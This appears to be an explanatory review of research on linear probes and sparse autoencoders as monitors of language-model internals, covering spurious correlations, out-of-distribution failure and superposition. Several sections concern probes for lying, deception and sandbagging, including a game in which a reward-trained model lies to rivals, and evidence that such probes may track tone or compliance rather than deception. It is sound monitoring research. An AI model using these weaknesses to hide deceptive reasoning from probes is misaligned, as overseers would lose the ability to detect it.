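*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how a correlation in the training data can make a probe misleading. In a game, a prompt gives a language model a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should report the bit truthfully to an ally and report the opposite to a rival. In conversations with allies, the true bit and the answer the model should give are always the same, so a probe trained on these conversations could be detecting either.

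One model, trained by reward to play the game, lied to rivals every time. A probe for the true bit, trained only on conversations with allies, had an AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals. It ranked almost every pair of cases the wrong way round, as a probe for the expected answer would. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations, so they still contained the true bit. From the first probe alone, a researcher could easily conclude, wrongly, that the model had learned to hide the truth.

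The second probe also had about twice as many training examples, and the prompt stated the bit outright, so the probe may have been reading a stored copy of the prompt. The main point still holds because it follows from the labels alone. Jayabahu also compared two probes that both had perfect accuracy on held-out conversations with allies. On the same conversations with rivals, one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986, a difference that no test on conversations with allies could have revealed.

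### Which property a probe detects

If two properties of a text always coincide in the training data, a probe could learn to detect either one. Experiments in 2026 tested which one probes detect, using 37 properties that included language, tone, the presence of code, lying and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). In one test, the training data contained only Spanish code and English prose. The researchers then tested the probe on Spanish prose and English code to see whether it sorted texts by language or by whether they were code or prose.

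They could build all four combinations for 663 pairs of properties, and they ran each pair with the correlation in both directions, for a total of 1,326 contests. They measured the outcome in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds that the classifier gives to one class over the other. They gave each property a feature strength, a single number chosen so that the difference between two strengths predicts the outcome, much as chess ratings do. If language has a strength of 9 and code has a strength of 4, the predicted log-odds are 5, or odds of about 148 to 1 in favour of the class that matches the language.

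With strengths estimated from all the other pairs, the stronger property won 96.5% of the time for probes. When one property beat a second and the second beat a third, the first also beat the third 99.7% of the time.

A little algebra explains most of it. Suppose Spanish shifts the average activations by a vector a and English by −a, while code shifts them by b and prose by −b. The average for Spanish code is then a + b and the average for English prose is −a − b, relative to the midpoint. A simple probe scores a text by how far it lies along the line joining the two averages. Spanish prose lies at a − b, so its score is proportional to

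(a + b)·(a − b) = |a|² − |b|²

If language shifts the activations further than code does, the score is positive and the probe classifies the text as Spanish. Any overlap between the two directions cancels out, so shifts of length 3 for language and 2 for code give a score of 3² − 2² = 5. Strongly penalised logistic regression behaves approximately like this simple probe, and the measured shifts predicted the probes' strengths well. Misleading backgrounds in the bird photographs had a similar advantage when they accounted for much of the variance.

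The ranking is discouraging for monitoring because lying, harmfulness and sycophancy were among the weakest properties, while language and unusual spelling were among the strongest. Making the weaker property more extreme, for instance by turning every sentence into a blatant lie, shifted the probes' log-odds by only about 0.22 on average and changed the winner in one contest out of 663. If the lies and honest texts used to train a probe also differ in tone, the probe is therefore likely to detect tone instead of lying.

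The researchers also fine-tuned all the language model's weights so that it named the class itself. One number per property still predicted 92.4% of the winners, but the ranking changed, with a rank correlation of 0.63 between the two methods. For example, a random string of characters planted in the text was much stronger in fine-tuning than its small effect on the average activations would suggest.

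Fine-tuning was easier to steer than probes. Naming the intended property in the prompt usually moved the fine-tuned model towards it but hardly moved the probes. More extreme examples shifted the log-odds by 3.7 on average, and harmfulness competed more strongly with other properties in a larger model. But when two properties were about equally strong, roughly 40% of fine-tuning runs produced a model that gave nearly every text the same label.

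Adding a third combination to the training data, such as Spanish prose labelled as prose, broke the correlation and led to correct answers on the fourth combination in 69% of cases. This failed when the difference in strength was more than about 12.7, and most of these failures involved properties such as lying.

The main experiments used a model with only 1.7 billion weights and passages written by another language model. The ranking for probes was almost identical in four other models, with rank correlations of 0.98 to 0.99. But AI systems ran most of the experiments, and nobody reviewed the code in detail. The researchers gave their overall account about an 80% chance of being right and expected at least one of their conclusions to be wrong.

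### Probes on new data

Other work shows the same weakness in probes proposed for practical use. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts how early truth probes failed on changes as simple as adding "not". In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight published probes for truth, lying or deception on data in which truth conflicted with something it normally accompanies.

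In one test, the instruction is to give the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets. The correct answer, "(13)", is in round brackets, while the wrong answer, "[11]", is in square brackets as instructed. A probe that detects compliance with instructions will label the wrong answer as honest. In a second test, earlier examples in the prompt make a false answer more likely than a true one. In a third, the model plays a character who privately believes something false. Each of the eight probes failed at least one of these tests.

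The researchers then trained a linear probe on elementary facts and on examples in which the true answer conflicts with an instruction. This probe passed all three tests. Since the older probes were linear too, this suggests that the training data caused much of the problem. The new probe could still depend on a cue that none of the tests covers.

Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026), in *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, trained probes on seven models to predict people's language proficiency from essays they had written in a foreign language. The essays came from nine collections in seven languages. The probes' agreement with human ratings, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, averaged 0.587 when the test essays came from the same collections as the training essays. It averaged 0.379 on collections left out of training, only 0.043 higher than a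 model that used just essay length, sentence length and word length.

Some of this drop may be due to differences in how the collections were rated, since even a perfect measure of proficiency would agree less well with the ratings in a new collection. But topic and language also differed between collections and correlated with proficiency, so the probes had many ways to predict the ratings without measuring proficiency itself.

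More examples help only if they cover enough kinds of text. Checkervarty trained probes on different numbers of artificial conversations and tested them on 14 datasets. Probes for high-stakes situations were close to their best with 80 examples, and a probe trained on one kind of conversation scored 0.98 on the others. Probes for whether an assistant had followed instructions scored 0.80 on kinds of conversation they weren't trained on, and cutting their training set from 590 examples to 80 reduced AUROC by up to 0.21. Within a single kind of conversation, probes for both concepts made half of their total gain with only about ten examples.

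### Directions that transfer

When a probe fails on new data, the activations may still contain the relevant information. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained deception probes on role-playing scenarios and tested them on three other datasets, two about insider trading and one about sandbagging (deliberately performing badly). They first reduced the activations of Llama 3.1 8B to 100 principal components, the directions along which the training data varied most. Probes trained on the test domains themselves scored 0.87 to 0.95 with these components, so the reduction had kept the relevant information.

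Next, they searched for components on which a probe trained only on role-playing would transfer to a new domain. They started with none and repeatedly added the component that most improved the score on labelled examples from that domain. The search stopped at 8 to 15 components, depending on the dataset, and the resulting probes did nearly as well as ones trained on the new domain. They evaluated these probes on examples that the search had not used, which avoids selection leakage, but the search still needs labels that a developer facing a new domain would not have.

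None of the simpler rankings found these components reliably. Choosing the components that varied most worked only on the easiest dataset. Choosing those with the largest weights in the original probe did about as well as using all the activations, which suggests that the probe relied most on directions specific to role-playing. Even choosing those with the largest weights in a probe trained on the new domain gave worse-than-chance results for sandbagging after the researchers refitted the weights on role-playing data.

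Using a language model to select components worked better. The model read the texts with the highest and lowest values on each component, described the difference, and rated whether that difference would carry over to other settings. The researchers kept the 19 highest-rated components, without using any data from the new domains.

| Test data | All activations | Components chosen by the judge | Components chosen with test labels |
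|---|---|---|---|
| Insider trading report | 0.706 | 0.881 | 0.929 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.662 | 0.832 |

The judge closed 78% of the gap in the first case and 25% in the second. These results are promising, but they come from one model and one source of training data.

### Superposition

If a few directions transfer well and most do not, a better set of directions might make good probes easier to find. Raw activations may be a poor set partly because of superposition, which may also contribute to the fragility of image classifiers. A language model probably needs to represent far more concepts than a layer has activations, and it can store them in overlapping directions as long as few are active at once.

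Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, express this as x = Az. The vector z has one entry for each of m concepts, most of them zero, and x has d activations, where d is smaller than m. Each column a_j of the matrix A is the direction for concept j. A linear probe b_i for concept i then reads

b_i·x = z_1(b_i·a_1) + z_2(b_i·a_2) + … + z_m(b_i·a_m)

Ideally, b_i·a_i is 1 and all the other products are zero, but this can't hold for every concept at once when m is larger than d. The other products that aren't zero are interference, and they can add up when many concepts are active, as the small overlaps did in the attacks on image classifiers.

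### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to undo superposition by converting the activations into a much longer list of numbers, called latents, of which only a few are active for any text. In its basic form, it computes

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

where ReLU sets negative values to zero and x̂ is a reconstruction of the original activations x. Training requires no labels. It adjusts the two matrices W and the two constants b to minimise

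‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (the sum of the absolute values in z)

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is an L1 penalty, as in the lasso, that keeps most latents at zero. Some versions drop the penalty and keep only a fixed number of the largest latents. Each column of W_dec is the direction that one latent represents, and together the columns form the SAE's dictionary.

Ng's results on rotation explain why this might help a probe. A concept in the raw activations is usually spread over many coordinates, so an L1 penalty has no particular advantage. If the SAE has a single latent for the concept, a sparse probe should need only a few examples to find it. But the probe is fit on tens of thousands of latents or more, and those active in only a few of the training texts can match the labels by chance, as rare words can.

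### The test on 113 datasets

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether the advantage exists in practice. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline made the front page or whether a sentence is grammatical. Their main model was Gemma 2 9B, with SAEs of about 16,000, 131,000 and a million latents. For each task, they picked the 16 or 128 latents whose average activations differed most between the two classes and fitted a logistic regression to them with an L1 penalty.

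They compared the SAE probes with five ordinary methods that used the raw activations, including logistic regression with an L2 penalty. Since any method can win on some datasets by luck, they tested whether a developer would gain from having SAE probes available. For each task, they chose the method with the best validation score, both with and without SAE probes among the options, and compared the test scores. With plentiful, balanced data, an SAE probe had the best validation score in 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding SAE probes to the options slightly lowered the average test score.

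They then made the tasks harder in ways that should have favoured sparse features. They cut the training set to as few as two examples, made one class as rare as 5%, and flipped up to half of the training labels. They also tested probes on shifted data for eight tasks, for instance after translating the text or changing how names were written. On average, SAE probes did worse than plain logistic regression in all four conditions, and adding them to the available methods did not meaningfully improve results with scarce or unbalanced data. Llama 3.1 8B gave similar results with scarce data, unbalanced classes and wrong labels.

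An earlier report found a small advantage for SAE probes that used every word of a text. Kantamneni and colleagues partly reproduced this result. Across 60 datasets, these probes beat a baseline that used only the last word 19.6% of the time. When the baseline could also use the whole text, that figure fell to 8.7%.

### Removing latents that look spurious

People can often tell what a latent responds to, which is a clear advantage over raw activations. Kantamneni and colleagues used this to test whether spurious latents explained the failures on shifted data. For three tasks, a language model described the eight most predictive latents, and another ranked them by relevance to the task. The researchers then dropped the least relevant ones.

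With only the most relevant latent kept, AUROC on shifted data rose by 0.024 for detecting the phrase "living room" and by 0.052 for judging whether a sentence answers a question. For the third task, identifying politicians among historical figures, the main text reports that AUROC "increased" by 0.077 after pruning, but it almost certainly should read "decreased". The appendix states that pruning failed on this task, and the main text concludes that the task needs all eight latents.

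Even the two gains were small compared with the losses caused by the shift. The best latent for "living room" had an AUROC of 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 after translation into French. It was clearly relevant, but it responded to the English phrase and not the French one, and removing spurious latents cannot fix a latent that is too narrow. The descriptions were also unreliable. The latent ranked last for this task was described as being about laboratory equipment, yet it had the highest AUROC of all eight in French, at 0.65.

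SAE latents did help the researchers notice a flaw in a dataset of human and AI-written text. One latent separated the two with an AUROC of 0.82, but it responded mainly to punctuation. The AI texts tended to end with a full stop and the human ones with a space. Logistic regression on the raw activations also responded most to punctuation, so an SAE was convenient for finding the problem but not necessary.

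### Better results for sparse features

The evidence from image models is more favourable, though mixed. In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) trained linear classifiers on ImageNet photographs, using either a network's final activations or SAE latents computed from those activations. They then tested the classifiers on other kinds of pictures of the same objects. The table shows accuracy in percent.

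| Network | ImageNet | New photographs | Sketches | Hard photographs | Art |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 83.2 | 75.0 | 62.2 | 58.2 | 75.2 |
| DINOv2 with SAE | 83.8 | 75.5 | 63.4 | 61.8 | 66.3 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 70.2 | 53.5 | 42.1 | 57.5 |
| CLIP with SAE | 81.9 | 72.5 | 53.8 | 39.6 | 55.8 |
| ResNet | 80.1 | 68.6 | 28.8 | 5.0 | 27.3 |
| ResNet with SAE | 78.3 | 66.4 | 25.4 | 2.6 | 23.2 |

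The SAE helped DINOv2 on three of the four shifted datasets but lowered its score on art by almost nine points, and it made ResNet worse on every dataset. Olson and colleagues suggest that ResNet's activations are less general because it was trained only on ImageNet. They acknowledge that more careful tuning might have improved the classifiers without an SAE.

Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) looked for latents that show whether a model can answer a question in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*. Within one dataset, the best latents were about 80% accurate, compared with 90% for a linear probe. On other datasets, the accuracy of both was inconsistent. A few latents recognised unanswerable questions about invented celebrities, where the linear probe did badly, but the latents and the probe both did poorly on a set of yes-or-no questions. Some of the failed cases had good latents, but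 the usual method of ranking latents on the training data missed them. Yoo and Skapars had the same problem with principal components.

Researchers also use latents to remove an unwanted cue from a classifier. The best-known method, SHIFT, was first tested on predicting professions from biographies without relying on gender. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* argues that this task is too simple to validate the method. It also reports promising results from later work on more complex data, though the settings were still fairly artificial.

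A method that relies on individual latents also needs them to be reproducible. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained SAEs repeatedly on the same activations from different random starting points. In the models most affected, about 47 of the 50 latents that mattered most to the language model had no counterpart in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 latents picked at random.

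The cause was a single direction that accounted for up to 99.9% of the variance in the activations. An SAE that limits only the number of active latents can build this direction from many different combinations, and each run found a different one. The same direction also inflates explained variance, the usual measure of quality. One SAE explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance in all other directions. Removing the dominant direction before training and adding it back afterwards raised the share of reproducible latents among the top 50 from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Adding an L1 penalty had a similar effect, because the penalty is lower for one well-aligned latent than for several that partly cancel. Some of the disappointing results from older SAEs may therefore be due to how they were trained.

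### New combinations of concepts

Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, argue that superposition makes both linear probes and SAEs fail when familiar concepts appear in new combinations. A small example shows how this happens to a linear probe. Suppose a model stores three concepts in two dimensions, with directions 120 degrees apart:

a_1 = (1, 0), a_2 = (−0.5, 0.87), a_3 = (−0.5, −0.87)

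In the training data, concept 2 always appears with either concept 1 or concept 3, and each active concept has a strength between 0 and 1. The probe b = (1, 0.58) is meant to detect concept 1. Its dot products with the directions for concepts 1, 2 and 3 are 1, 0 and −1. When concepts 1 and 2 are active, the probe's output equals the strength of concept 1. When concepts 2 and 3 are active, its output is zero or less, which correctly indicates that concept 1 is absent.

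The probe measures concept 1 perfectly until concepts 1 and 3 appear together. If their strengths are 0.9 and 0.6, the probe outputs only 0.3, so concept 1 seems weak or absent. More examples of the two original combinations would not reveal the error. Both strengths can still be recovered from the activations, because 0.9a_1 + 0.6a_3 is the only way to produce these activations from two of the three concepts with positive strengths. A method that searches for a few concepts that add up to the activations would find both concepts.

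Sparse coding is a search of this kind. For each set of activations x, it looks for the z that minimises

½‖x − Wz‖² + λ × (the sum of the absolute values in z)

where the columns of W are the concept directions. This is the lasso again, with directions as features and the activations of a single text as the data. An SAE replaces the search with one quick calculation learned from its training data, which may not suit combinations that were missing from those data.

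The difference matters more as more concepts are active at once. If k of m concepts are active, nonlinear methods such as sparse coding need a number of dimensions proportional to k ln(m/k). Garg and colleagues proved that linear probes need at least on the order of (k²/ln k) × ln(m/k). The k² comes from interference between concepts. To keep the total error from k active concepts below ε, each overlap between concept directions should be no larger than about ε/k. Random directions in d dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√d, so d has to grow like k².

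For a million concepts with 100 active at a time, Barin-Pacela and colleagues calculate that nonlinear recovery needs about 920 dimensions and linear recovery about 20,000. A typical language model has around 4,096, which would be enough for nonlinear recovery but far too few for linear recovery. Both calculations set the unknown constants in the formulas to 1. In their simulations, the constant for nonlinear recovery was closer to 2, which raises that estimate to about 1,800 dimensions, still below 4,096.

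The figure of 20,000 is less reliable. The theorem by Garg and colleagues applies only if the allowed error is larger than √5 × k^1.5/√m, which is 2.2 in this example. Concept strengths in the theorem lie between −1 and 1, so always answering zero would give an error of at most 1. The theorem also requires every concept to be readable in every possible combination, while a developer may need to detect only one concept in ordinary text. The growth rates are a good reason to expect trouble for linear probes, but they do not establish that a model with 4,096 dimensions is too small for linear probes to work.

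Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested the argument on simulated activations, leaving some combinations of concepts out of the training data. When given the true directions, sparse coding was about 97% accurate on the new combinations, even with 10,000 concepts. SAEs did no better than linear probes on the raw activations. To test whether the SAE's quick calculation was the cause, the researchers replaced it with a full sparse-coding search but kept the SAE's dictionary. This hardly helped, because many of the dictionary's directions were wrong and a search can't recover concepts from wrong directions.

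Older dictionary-learning methods did better than SAEs on small problems. With up to 500 concepts, they gave 92% accuracy on new combinations, compared with 83% for a linear probe. With 5,000 concepts they also failed, and the directions they learned had a cosine similarity of only about 0.25 with the true ones. On a 100-concept problem, extra training data greatly improved the older methods but did not close the gap for SAEs.

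Sparse coding's gains were small on real language models. Across eight text-classification tasks with Gemma 2 2B, sparse coding with a learned dictionary averaged 95.8% accuracy, a linear probe on the raw activations 95.6%, and an SAE 94.6%. With the much smaller Pythia 70M, sparse coding averaged 92.4% and the other two methods 92.2%. These tasks did not involve new combinations of concepts, because no public benchmark withholds known combinations in natural text.
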